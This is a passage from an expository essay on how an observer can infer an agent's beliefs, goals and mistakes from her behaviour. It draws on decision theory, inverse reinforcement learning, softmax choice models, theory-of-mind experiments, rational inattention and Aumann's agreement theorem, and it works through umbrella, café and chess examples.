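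Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, had already proposed axioms for deriving probabilities and state-dependent utilities together. They also require the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. In the umbrella case, the observer could rule out one of the two descriptions by asking the woman what she would do if the chance of rain were 30%. With the original costs, taking the umbrella would cost 0.7 and leaving it 1.5, so she would take it. With the rescaled costs, taking it would cost 1.12 and leaving it 0.6, so she would leave it.

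According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), however, this system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique result. The same article develops another set of axioms, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises Karni and Schmeidler's main result. In this paper, an agent ranks both ordinary acts and lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as a 30% chance of "rain and no umbrella". The two rankings must agree within any single state.

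These repairs add a new kind of evidence. Nobody can set the chance of rain to 30% and watch what the woman does, so the observer has to ask her to imagine it. He must also assume that she reasons about an imaginary 30% as she does about her real beliefs. That assumption is fair for a Bayesian agent, but doubtful for a patient who ignores base rates or for anyone who hears "30%" and thinks "probably not".

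### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Different goals can explain the same behaviour even when the observer knows exactly what the agent believes. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens when the agent's actions affect what she can do later. Their paper surveys two fields that try to infer preferences from sequences of choices: dynamic discrete choice, from econometrics, and inverse reinforcement learning, from machine learning. Both describe an agent by her reward for each action in each situation, her beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards.

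If an agent faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, an observer can learn at most ten numbers from her behaviour, the probability of the first action in each situation, but her rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain about 200 unknowns. Researchers often assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true frequencies. This removes most of the unknowns, but an observer who wants to find out what she believes cannot use this assumption, because it already specifies her beliefs.

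Her rewards remain undetermined even with that assumption. Write $r(s,a)$ for her reward, $\beta$ for the discount factor and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for the chance that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. For any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, the reward

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

leads to exactly the same behaviour. The added terms work like a loan. When she sets off for a new situation she receives its $h$ in advance, and when she gets there she pays it back. Over her whole path the advances and repayments cancel, apart from the repayment for her starting point, which she can do nothing about.

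Suppose a woman walks north every morning to a café, where coffee is worth 10 to her, and a reward one step later is worth 0.9 times as much. Walking north is then worth 9, and walking south, where there is nothing she wants, is worth 0. If $h$ is 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else, the new reward is 9 for walking north and 0 for the coffee. An observer who adopts this reward will conclude that she likes the walk north and is indifferent to the coffee. He will still predict her choice correctly every morning, because walking north is still worth 9 and walking south is still worth 0.

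Real people are less regular, and both fields usually allow for this with softmax choice, where an action's probability rises exponentially with its expected value. An observer can then fit any behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the woman walks north on 90% of mornings, her reward is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for north and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for south. If the observer does this for every situation, all situations are equally valuable to the woman, so she has no reason to think ahead. A softmax choice between −0.11 and −2.30 then gives back 90% and 10%. The same method would fit her behaviour however she chose her route.

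Economists often choose among the equivalent rewards by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, a model can fit behaviour perfectly even though its rewards are wrong. Inference is also easier in the opposite case, where the observer knows the agent's goal and wants to learn her beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about this case. If an agent's utilities are known and she keeps choosing well when someone alters her surroundings in many different ways, her choices reveal her causal model of the world. Levine adds that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, even in principle.

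### When the agent may also be irrational

The women in the umbrella and café examples choose sensibly, given what they want and believe. An observer of a non-Bayesian agent also doesn't know how the agent gets from her beliefs and goals to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this by a "planner", a function that takes any set of rewards and returns a complete rule of behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Since they don't represent her beliefs separately, it must also contain her prior.

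Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so he has nothing more to learn from watching her. His task is to split this behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. They prove that every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

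A chess beginner might often lose her queen to a knight fork. Each row of the table describes her differently, but all five descriptions predict the same move in every position.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | She looks two moves ahead and overlooks forks |
| Nothing | She makes a fixed move in each position, whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
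| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | She takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| To lose | She plans like the player in the first row, but as if her goals were reversed |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. If $\pi(s)$ is her move in position $s$, the reward in the third row is

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

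The fourth row reverses the sign of this reward and has the planner minimise it instead of maximising it. In the second row, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner contains a complete record of her play. Each of these pairs puts all the information about her behaviour in one half and almost none in the other.

An observer would normally dismiss such descriptions as contrived, and Occam's razor is the usual way to make that objection precise. Armstrong and Mindermann judge each pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as the prior over all programs does, and argue that this doesn't help the observer rule out the contrived descriptions.

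Suppose that the shortest description of the beginner's play takes a million bits. A program that computes her play by applying a planner to a reward might need 100 bits besides the pair itself. Any pair that produces her play must therefore take at least 999,900 bits, or it would give a shorter description of her play. A few more lines of code, say another 100 bits, can turn the description of her play into any of the degenerate pairs. Those pairs therefore need at most 1,000,100 bits, so no other pair can be more than 200 bits shorter.

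A description of a player who wants to lose is about as simple as a description of one who wants to win, because a program can turn either into the other by changing two signs. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward from its opposite. This claim is a little too strong. They prove that the two descriptions differ in length by at most a small constant, but in the prior over programs, a difference of only 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. However, which description is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has "maximise" or "minimise" as a basic command, so an observer who relied on those 20 bits would be inferring the player's wishes from the design of the language.

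The other half of the argument is that a reasonable description is longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann state only as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable planner has to include the details of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The need for such detail proves little by itself, because a full record of behaviour also includes the size of every bias.

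The important question is how much information the split adds to that record, and their better evidence is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular split therefore also contains information about whoever made it. Even a small amount would matter, because 100 extra bits reduce a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

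Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow a pair that combines two of them, using one for half of the situations and the other for the rest.

Looking inside the agent might help, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think she is probably ahead, given the cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win a large pot, and think from his manner that he has the tens. The two explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who is winning.

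If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But an observer would have to know that a variable with a name like "win probability" represents that probability, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain. The observer could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's hand. People would do this in practice, though Armstrong and Mindermann say that interpreting her behaviour in that situation already assumes a great deal.

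People tend to agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone.

### Prediction without a unique split

An observer who only wants to predict the beginner's next move doesn't need to choose between the five descriptions, because they all predict the same moves. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, an observer who knows her behaviour in every position can already predict it perfectly. Their result matters more to someone who wants to act on her behalf. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy he follows, his shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the worst shortfall any policy could have.

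Real observers see only some of an agent's behaviour and have to guess the rest, which makes simplicity more useful than the chess table suggests. An observer who has watched the beginner in 2,000 positions could list her moves, but the list wouldn't predict her move in a new position. The rule "she plays to win and overlooks forks" is shorter and does predict it. Once he has found that rule, a degenerate description can reproduce it and predict equally well. A preference for simplicity can therefore help him find her strategy, even though he can't use it to work out what she wants.

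Whether he needs the right split between probabilities and costs when she receives new information depends on how she uses it. The woman with the umbrella can be described as giving rain a 20% chance with ordinary costs or a 50% chance with rescaled costs. Suppose her barometer shows a reading that is half as likely before rain as before dry weather. If she follows Bayes' rule, her odds of rain fall from 1:4 to 1:8 on the first description and from 1:1 to 1:2 on the second. The expected cost of taking the umbrella is then 0.89 on the first description and 1.07 on the second, and the expected cost of leaving it is 0.56 and 0.67, so she leaves it in both cases.

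The two descriptions agree for every barometer reading. Evidence multiplies the probability of each state by its likelihood in that state, and the rescaled losses still cancel the difference between the priors. On either description, she leaves the umbrella whenever the likelihood ratio for rain is below 0.8. So the observer needs to know how she interprets the barometer, but not what she believed before she looked at it.

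This stops being true if the information replaces her prior. Suppose a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain and she adopts that figure. Then, as in the hypothetical question, she will take the umbrella if her costs are the ordinary ones and leave it if they are the rescaled ones, and her choices on earlier mornings don't show which costs she has. The same happens if she ignores base rates and goes by the barometer alone. After the reading above, she believes the chance of rain is one in three. On the first description she takes the umbrella, because the expected cost is 0.67 if she takes it and 1.67 if she leaves it. On the second she leaves it, because those costs are 1.07 and 0.67. In this example, the observer can predict her choices without knowing her prior if she is Bayesian, but not if she neglects her prior.

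The same problem arises for goals when the setting changes. Two observers may have agreed about every morning until the café moves to the southern street. Then the one who thinks the woman likes coffee will expect her to walk south, while the one who thinks she likes the northern street will expect her to keep walking north. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that equivalent rewards can predict different behaviour once actions lead to different places.

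They illustrate it with an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) on a simulated four-legged ant. One training method implied a reward that depended on the original conditions, and the ant it trained failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. A second method tried to separate the reward from the ant's surroundings, and with that reward the ant learned a new way to crawl. Theory guarantees the separation only if each action's result is certain and the reward depends only on the situation. In the café example, the second condition would rule out a reward for choosing a street.

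An observer can predict the effects of some changes without knowing which reward the agent has. If the coffee becomes more expensive, and the observer knows that the increase lowers her reward by 2, the value of walking north falls from 9 to 7.2 under either reward, because the price affects both in the same way and each street still leads where it did. Rawat and Rust report two studies showing that certain predictions of this kind hold even when the data do not determine the agent's rewards.

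Economists often need to predict the effects of changes that no one has yet seen. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone is almost no guide to what drivers would do under a much lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) that estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce their carbon dioxide emissions. For this forecast, the researchers had to assume more about what drivers want and expect than they could learn from past choices. Similarly, on the morning the café moves, the observer outside it has to decide whether people are more likely to walk somewhere for the coffee or for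 the street.

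## The view that assumptions about error make beliefs recoverable

Many cognitive scientists and econometricians think that the observer outside the café should state his assumptions about people explicitly. He writes down how he assumes the woman plans and what kinds of mistakes she makes. He uses these assumptions to calculate how likely each action would be under each belief she might hold, and then applies Bayes' rule. His conclusions about her beliefs therefore depend on both her behaviour and his assumptions.

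### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers met this problem when they asked how anyone could interpret a stranger whose language nobody else speaks. If she looks at a grey sky and utters a sentence, she may mean that it will rain, or she may mean that it will stay dry and be wrong. Donald Davidson's answer, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), was a principle of charity. The interpreter should assume that she is mostly right, judged by his own beliefs, and work out what she means on that basis.

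David Lewis took up the question in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", and his version is close to the one in the 2006 exchange about bunches of atoms. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is charity, which requires us to credit Karl with roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place. This allows for understandable mistakes. If Karl has seen a thousand white swans and no black ones, we should expect him to believe that all swans are white.

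Charity rules out the chess player who secretly wants to lose and plans in reverse. In Bayesian terms, it is a strong prior over combinations of beliefs, goals and ways of planning, and it does not come from Karl's behaviour. Lewis admits that the standard is only our opinion, and asks whether we would rather use an opinion we don't hold. That seems a fair reply, since an observer can only use his own prior. But charity can mislead him about someone who reasons badly. Suppose a patient ignores base rates and panics after a positive test. Panic would be reasonable if he thought the disease was common, so a charitable interpreter may credit him with that belief. To avoid this, the interpreter needs some account of the errors people make in reasoning.

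### Softmax choice

The most common account is softmax choice, in which people usually take the better action and make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. An agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{k\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{k\,EU(a')}}$$

where $EU(a)$ is the action's expected utility by her own beliefs and $k$ is her sensitivity to differences in it. If $k$ is zero she chooses at random, and if $k$ is very large she almost always takes the best action.

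Take the woman with the umbrella and her ordinary losses, 5 for a soaking and 1 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day. If she puts the chance of rain at $p$, she expects to lose $1-p$ by taking it and $5p$ by leaving it, so taking it is better by $6p-1$. An observer who thinks it equally likely that she puts the chance at 10% or at 40% sees her take the umbrella. How much he learns depends on her sensitivity:

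| Sensitivity | Takes it if she thinks 10% | Takes it if she thinks 40% | Observer's new probability that she thinks 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| 10 | 2% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

An agent's actions are strong evidence of her beliefs if she is careful and weak evidence if she is careless. An observer can use this fact only if he knows which kind of agent he is watching.

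A longer record doesn't tell him. If she takes the umbrella on a fraction $f$ of a great many similar mornings, the formula gives her belief as

$$p=\frac{1}{6}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{f}{1-f}\right)$$

For $f$ = 80%, her belief is 40% if her sensitivity is 1, 28% if it is 2, and 63% if it is one half. The data exclude a sensitivity below about 0.28, because someone that careless would take the umbrella on fewer than 80% of mornings even if she were certain of rain. Every sensitivity above that fits the data exactly when paired with some belief.

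He could measure her sensitivity on mornings when he already knows what she believes. If she takes the umbrella 40% of the time when a forecaster she trusts announces a 10% chance of rain, and 80% of the time when the forecaster announces 40%, her sensitivity is about 1. To use this figure on other mornings, he has to assume that she is no more careless when she relies on her own judgement.

Economists often justify the same formula without supposing that anyone makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that these economists assume the agent sees things the observer doesn't, such as how heavy her bag is that morning. If these unseen influences follow an extreme value distribution, an agent who always makes her best choice will look to the observer exactly like a softmax agent. He can infer her belief about rain in the same way on either interpretation. The difference matters if he wants to advise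 her, because a reminder would help if she is careless but not if her bag is heavy.

### Agents who reason about other agents

An agent's choice often depends on what she expects other people to do, in which case her beliefs include a model of their reasoning. Level-k models make such beliefs recoverable by limiting the number of steps in that reasoning. In a well-known game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and names 33, and a level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and names 22. Players who reasoned perfectly and expected everyone else to do the same would all name 0.

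The economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). First guesses clustered near 33 and 22, and the average was about 37, which made the winning number about 24. A player who assumed everyone else was perfectly rational would have lost to one who expected them to stop after one or two steps of reasoning.

In a large group, an observer can use a player's guess to infer what average she expects. If she wants to win and names 22, she expects an average of 33. But he can't tell how many steps ahead she can reason. Someone who can reason twenty steps ahead would still name 33 if she expected everyone else to guess at random.

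Level-k models avoid the regress that the reflective oracle was built to handle, because each player believes that the others reason one step less than she does. But this makes every player above level 0 wrong about anyone at her own level. A level-2 player can't consider that another player might be modelling her as a level-1 player.

Other models put one softmax agent inside another. For example, a chess player might choose between a quiet move worth 0 points and a trap. The trap wins her a queen, worth 9 points, if her opponent overlooks it, and loses her 1 point if he sees it. If she thinks he will overlook it with probability $q$, the trap's expected value is $10q-1$ points. With a softmax sensitivity of 1, she sets the trap 98% of the time if $q$ is one half, and 38% of the time if $q$ is 5%. An observer who considered these two values of $q$ equally likely, and then sees her set the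 trap, thinks it 72% likely that $q$ is one half, meaning that she has a low opinion of her opponent.

He can add further layers, such as what she thinks her opponent thinks of her, but the work grows quickly. With ten possible types at each layer, three layers give a thousand combinations. So researchers usually stop after a layer or two, though they seldom have direct evidence that the people they study stop there too.

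### Models of particular mistakes

Softmax errors are random, but many human errors are systematic. An observer can allow for systematic errors by building them into the planner he attributes to the agent.

False beliefs are the simplest case, and people seem to allow for them without being taught to. In a 2017 study by Chris Baker and colleagues, *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*, participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. The animations had three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces, one of them hidden behind a building. In one animation, the student passes the Korean truck, walks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought that truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican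 truck appears.

Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the inferences of a Bayesian observer that assumes a roughly rational planner and infers beliefs and desires together. The inferences matched the ratings well, more closely for desires than for beliefs. They also matched better than those of versions that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, or did not mind how far he walked. The experiment is good evidence that people reason in roughly this way, but it can't show how often they are right about one another, because the student was a moving figure on a screen and had no beliefs.

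Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman added inconsistent preferences in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). In one of their cases, a man walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the chain was closer to where he started. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he should have gone to the closer branch. An observer who allows only for random error has to treat the longer walk as a mistake.

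Hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that, explains it better. Suppose, for illustration, that the café is worth 42 to the man and a doughnut 20, and that he divides each value by one plus the delay in minutes. When he sets out, the café is six minutes away and worth 42/7 = 6. The closer doughnut shop is three minutes away and worth 20/4 = 5, and the one on his route is four minutes away and worth 20/5 = 4. So he heads for the café. Four minutes later he is at the door of the shop on his route, where a doughnut is worth 20 and the café, still two minutes away, is worth 42/3 = 14. An observer using this model can conclude that the man prefers the café and didn't foresee the temptation. People whom Evans and colleagues asked to explain similar behaviour also mentioned temptation and false beliefs.

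The same walk fits a man who loves doughnuts and wrongly believed that the closer branch was shut. A richer model of error doesn't determine which explanation is right, but it helps identify what to observe next, such as what he does on a day when he knows both branches are open.

An agent may also have too little time or memory to plan well. Arwa Alanqary and colleagues modelled this in 2021, in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*. In their model, agents can confuse one goal with a similar one, stop planning too soon, or carry out an action they did not intend. Participants inferred agents' goals in a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and in a block-stacking task. The model explained these inferences better than the alternatives did.

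The observer's model needs to allow for mistakes. If a player uses her last key on the wrong door, she can no longer reach the red gem. An observer who assumes perfect planning gives this action zero probability if the red gem was her goal, so he rules that goal out permanently, even if she then goes to the gem's door and tries to open it. An observer who allows for short-sighted planning still gives that goal some probability.

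*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies agents with bad memories. Each agent applies Bayes' rule to what it remembers and chooses well given the resulting belief, but its memories decay, so its belief can change even when it observes nothing new. Zhu and colleagues place simulated agents in a T-shaped maze, where each agent sees an object in a room at the bottom and then has to walk to the arm that contains the same object. At every step, the agent forgets each stored sighting with probability $\theta$.

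The agents learn to allow for their own forgetfulness. With perfect memory, an agent looks once and goes straight to the right arm. At $\theta$ = 0.4, it stays to collect more sightings. This makes sense because it would remember a single sighting after three steps only 22% of the time, but would remember at least one of five 70% of the time. At $\theta$ = 0.7, the agent sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At $\theta$ = 1, it doesn't look and picks an arm at random.

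These habits let an observer infer how forgetful an agent is. In the experiment, the observer started with eleven equally likely values of $\theta$, simulated the memories an agent with each value might have, and gave more weight to the values that made the agent's actions likely. On average, the error in its estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps, the average error was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run where the true value was 0.4, the observer took some time to exclude 0.6 because agents with those values often act alike.

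Zhu and colleagues then used the estimates to run an assistant that could remind an agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant rarely intervened when $\theta$ was 0.3 or less and gave more help to moderately forgetful agents. When $\theta$ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on direct instructions, since an agent that forgetful would forget the reminder too. An assistant that treated every wrong turn as random error would have no reason to distinguish between these agents.

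### Known rewards and changed settings

An observer can replace some of these assumptions with evidence if he knows what the agent wants or can watch her in more than one setting.

Professional sport is a useful test case because the players clearly want to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong studied how leading professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. In equilibrium, a player who mixes directions should win equally often with each, since otherwise he would gain by using the better one more. The researchers rejected this prediction and found that most of the servers could have won significantly more often with a different mix. A preference for serving in one direction is not a plausible explanation, so either the servers have false beliefs about which serves work or they don't choose the best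 serve given what they believe. Knowing the reward removes one of the three unknowns, but separating the servers' beliefs from their way of choosing still requires an assumption about how they choose.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's reward can sometimes measure it in a setting where he knows the agent's beliefs. The woman's choices on ordinary mornings fit a belief in a 20% chance of rain with ordinary losses, or a 50% chance with losses of 2 for a soaking and 1.6 for a useless umbrella. Making the umbrella heavier doesn't help, because on both descriptions she stops taking it once it is 1.25 times as much trouble to carry. But in a week without rain, the observer could set and announce the probability that a sprinkler beside her path comes on. She would start to take the umbrella when this probability passed 17% if her losses were ordinary, or 44% if they were the other ones. Once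 he knows her losses, he can work out from her choices on ordinary mornings what she believes about rain. He has to assume that she trusts the announcement and minds a sprinkler exactly as much as rain.

Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents with known utilities also depends on finding the point at which the agent changes her mind. Levine illustrates it with a choice between two treatments, where a hidden factor determines which of them works. An experimenter sets the probability of the factor and watches where the agent switches. To put numbers on this, say that a doctor believes one treatment cures half of all patients, and that the other cures 20% of those without the factor and some unknown share $x$ of those with it. If she switches when three patients in seven have the factor, the two treatments must seem equally good to her at that point:

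$$\tfrac{3}{7}x+\tfrac{4}{7}(0.2)=0.5$$

So she believes that $x$ is 90%, whether or not that is true. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this step with many interventions until it recovers her whole causal model.

The theorem requires the agent to know which intervention is in force and to choose almost optimally under each one. The bound on the error in the recovered model grows as her choices get further from optimal, so the guarantee is weakest for the agents whose reasoning is worst. A later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel is more encouraging. According to Levine, it recovers an agent's model of how the world changes from her choices among goals that involve a chain of sub-goals. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the chain's length, so making the chain four times as long halves the error, even for agents that usually fail.

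### What costly attention can reveal about a prior

Economists have found one setting where an agent's mistakes reveal her prior. In models of rational inattention, a person can find out more before she chooses, but attention is costly, so she stops when further checking isn't worth the effort. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if the cost is proportional to the amount of information, in the technical sense of how much it is expected to reduce her uncertainty, then her choices follow a version of the softmax formula. For the umbrella,

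$$\ln\frac{P(\text{take}\mid\text{weather})}{P(\text{leave}\mid\text{weather})}=\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}+\frac{\text{advantage of taking it in that weather}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the cost of attention, and $P_0$ is how often she expects to take the umbrella, averaged over wet and dry days using her own prior.

With ordinary losses and an attention cost of 1, a woman whose prior for rain is 20% takes her umbrella on 98.5% of wet days and 14.2% of dry ones. If her prior is 40%, the figures are 99.6% and 38.4%. She checks the sky in both cases, but with the higher prior she needs less evidence of rain to take the umbrella, so she carries it needlessly much more often.

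An observer who records the weather and her choices can infer $\lambda$ and her belief about rain from how often she takes the umbrella, which is on 98.5% of wet days and 14.2% of dry ones. Her log-odds of taking it are 4.2 on wet days and −1.8 on dry ones, a difference of 6. The advantage of taking it is 5 on a wet day and −1 on a dry one, also a difference of 6, so $\lambda$ is 1. Her log-odds on dry days must be 1 less than the log-odds of $P_0$, so $P_0$ is 31%. Since $P_0$ is the average of 98.5% and 14.2%, weighted by how likely she thinks rain and no rain are, she must give rain a probability of 20%. The calculation doesn't use the true frequency of rain, so it would still give 20% if she had moved to a town where it rains every other day and hadn't adjusted her belief.

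Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, prove a much more general result. Their decision makers choose among several options, know part of each option's payoff, such as the price, and are uncertain about the rest. The researcher doesn't know the payoffs, the cost of attention or the decision makers' prior, which may be wrong. Kristensen and Zhu show that the researcher can still recover all three from enough data, up to some choices of scale, if the known part of the payoffs varies sufficiently and has a restricted form.

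Kristensen and Zhu's proof also requires that people don't differ in ways the researcher can't observe. When there are hidden differences, the researcher can still recover how the uncertain part of the payoffs depends on what he observes, but the result for the prior no longer holds. He can restore some of what is lost by assuming that the prior is not too far from the truth. That assumption is reasonable for shoppers who buy the same goods every week, but it is less useful to someone who is studying a group because he suspects that its beliefs are badly wrong.

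Even without hidden differences, the observer can't recover some priors from behavior. In the umbrella example, a woman who thinks the chance of rain is above about 63% takes the umbrella every day without looking at the sky, so the observer can't tell whether her prior is 65% or 95%. He also needs to know her losses. If he used losses of 2 and 1.6 instead of 5 and 1, the same record would lead him to infer a prior of 67%.

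### How often anyone checks the assumptions

Zhu and colleagues' results are impressive, but they come entirely from simulations in which the agents forget in exactly the way the observer assumes. The true value of $\theta$ is always one of the observer's eleven hypotheses, and both the agents and the observer know how the maze works. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents. They have shown that an observer can recover an agent's forgetfulness when the observer's model of memory is right. Only experiments with people could show whether people forget in this way.

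Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, come closer to a real test. Their participants played a game in which one person chooses between two ways of paying herself and a partner, who can only accept. Some participants predicted the choices of programmed agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed. A Bayesian model with softmax choice described these predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models that sort people into a few fixed types.

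A single choice in this game often fits several motives. Someone who takes 4 for herself and 4 for her partner instead of 5 and 1 may be generous, or she may feel guilty about being ahead. A choice between 3 each and 3 for herself with 5 for her partner is more informative, because a generous person prefers the larger total and guilt gives no reason to. Stanley and colleagues therefore drew the payoffs at random from all 625 combinations of the numbers from 1 to 5. They also asked participants to predict one another's choices, which reveals their beliefs more directly than their own choices do. The choosers disliked being ahead more than being behind, but the predictors had expected the opposite. The method had therefore found a belief about other people that those people's choices showed to be mistaken.

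Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked one of their assumptions. A predictor's guesses may look erratic because he thinks the chooser is erratic, or because he is careless himself. Their model uses one number for both, because the games were too short to estimate two. In the model, that number also affects how fast the predictor learns from each choice, so the model may misrepresent what a careless predictor believes about other people.

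Good predictions don't settle such questions. Rawat and Rust describe a reward model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. If drivers avoid a certain hill, the model can learn to route them around it without anyone knowing whether they dislike hills or wrongly think this one is slow.

An observer who can intervene has a better chance of catching a false assumption, unless the agent knows it is being watched. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) considers a drone that manoeuvres in front of an enemy radar to learn the radar's aims. He first tests whether the radar's responses are consistent with maximising any utility, and then estimates a set of utilities that would explain them instead of picking one. But he also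 discusses how a radar could hide its aims by deliberately choosing worse responses. An observer who assumes softmax choice would mistake these responses for noise, because softmax treats every departure from the best action as an accident.

Honest mistakes can mislead him too, if they are not the kind he has allowed for. Suppose that the woman with the umbrella knows that it rains on one day in five, but forgets this whenever she looks at her barometer, and goes by the reading alone. An observer who assumes that she follows Bayes' rule, apart from some random error in her choices, will conclude that she starts each day thinking rain is 50% likely. More barometer readings will only make him more certain of this wrong answer, because a woman who ignores her prior reaches the same belief after every reading as a woman whose prior is 50%.

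## What an observer must know about another agent's information

An observer who is wrong about how a woman uses her barometer will also be wrong about what she learned from it. So the five views differ first on whether an observer can work out what another agent knows from what it says. Hal Finney, a commenter in the 2006 discussion, gave an example where this is easy. Someone flips two fair coins out of sight. Ann learns how the first coin landed, Bob learns how the second landed, and each estimates the chance that both are heads. Both coins are heads, so each says "50%". Ann then reasons that Bob would have said "0%" if he had seen tails, so he must have seen heads, and the chance is 100%. Bob reasons the same way about her.

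Finney offered this as a counterexample to the rule that people who disagree should move toward each other. In a second version, everyone knows that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann says "50%" and Bob says "60%", but after hearing each other, both should move to 100%.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob says "50%" whatever he sees. In 100 such games, he would say "50%" in all 50 where he sees heads and in 10 of the 50 where he sees tails. So when Ann hears "50%", her probability that both coins are heads rises only to 50/60, or 83%. Because she revises her opinions of the coin and of Bob together, her probability that Bob is careless also rises, from 20% to 33%.

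If she were sure that Bob always says "50%", she would stay at 50%. If she knew that he had misheard the question and was estimating the chance of two tails, she would go to 0%. These answers differ only in what she assumes about how Bob produced his number, so she can't choose between them from the number alone.

A second round of talk might help. Suppose Bob knows that Ann is careful. If he is careful too, he will now say "100%". If he repeats "50%", she can conclude that he is careless and return to 50%. But she can conclude this only because she already had a correct description of both kinds of speaker.

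### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves the best-known result about what people can learn from each other's opinions. It considers two people who start with the same prior over the possible states of the world and then receive different information. Each person has an information partition, which divides the states into groups so that she can't tell apart the states within a group. With the two coins there are four states, HH, HT, TH and TT. Ann sees only the first coin, so her groups are {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. Bob sees only the second, so his are {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}.

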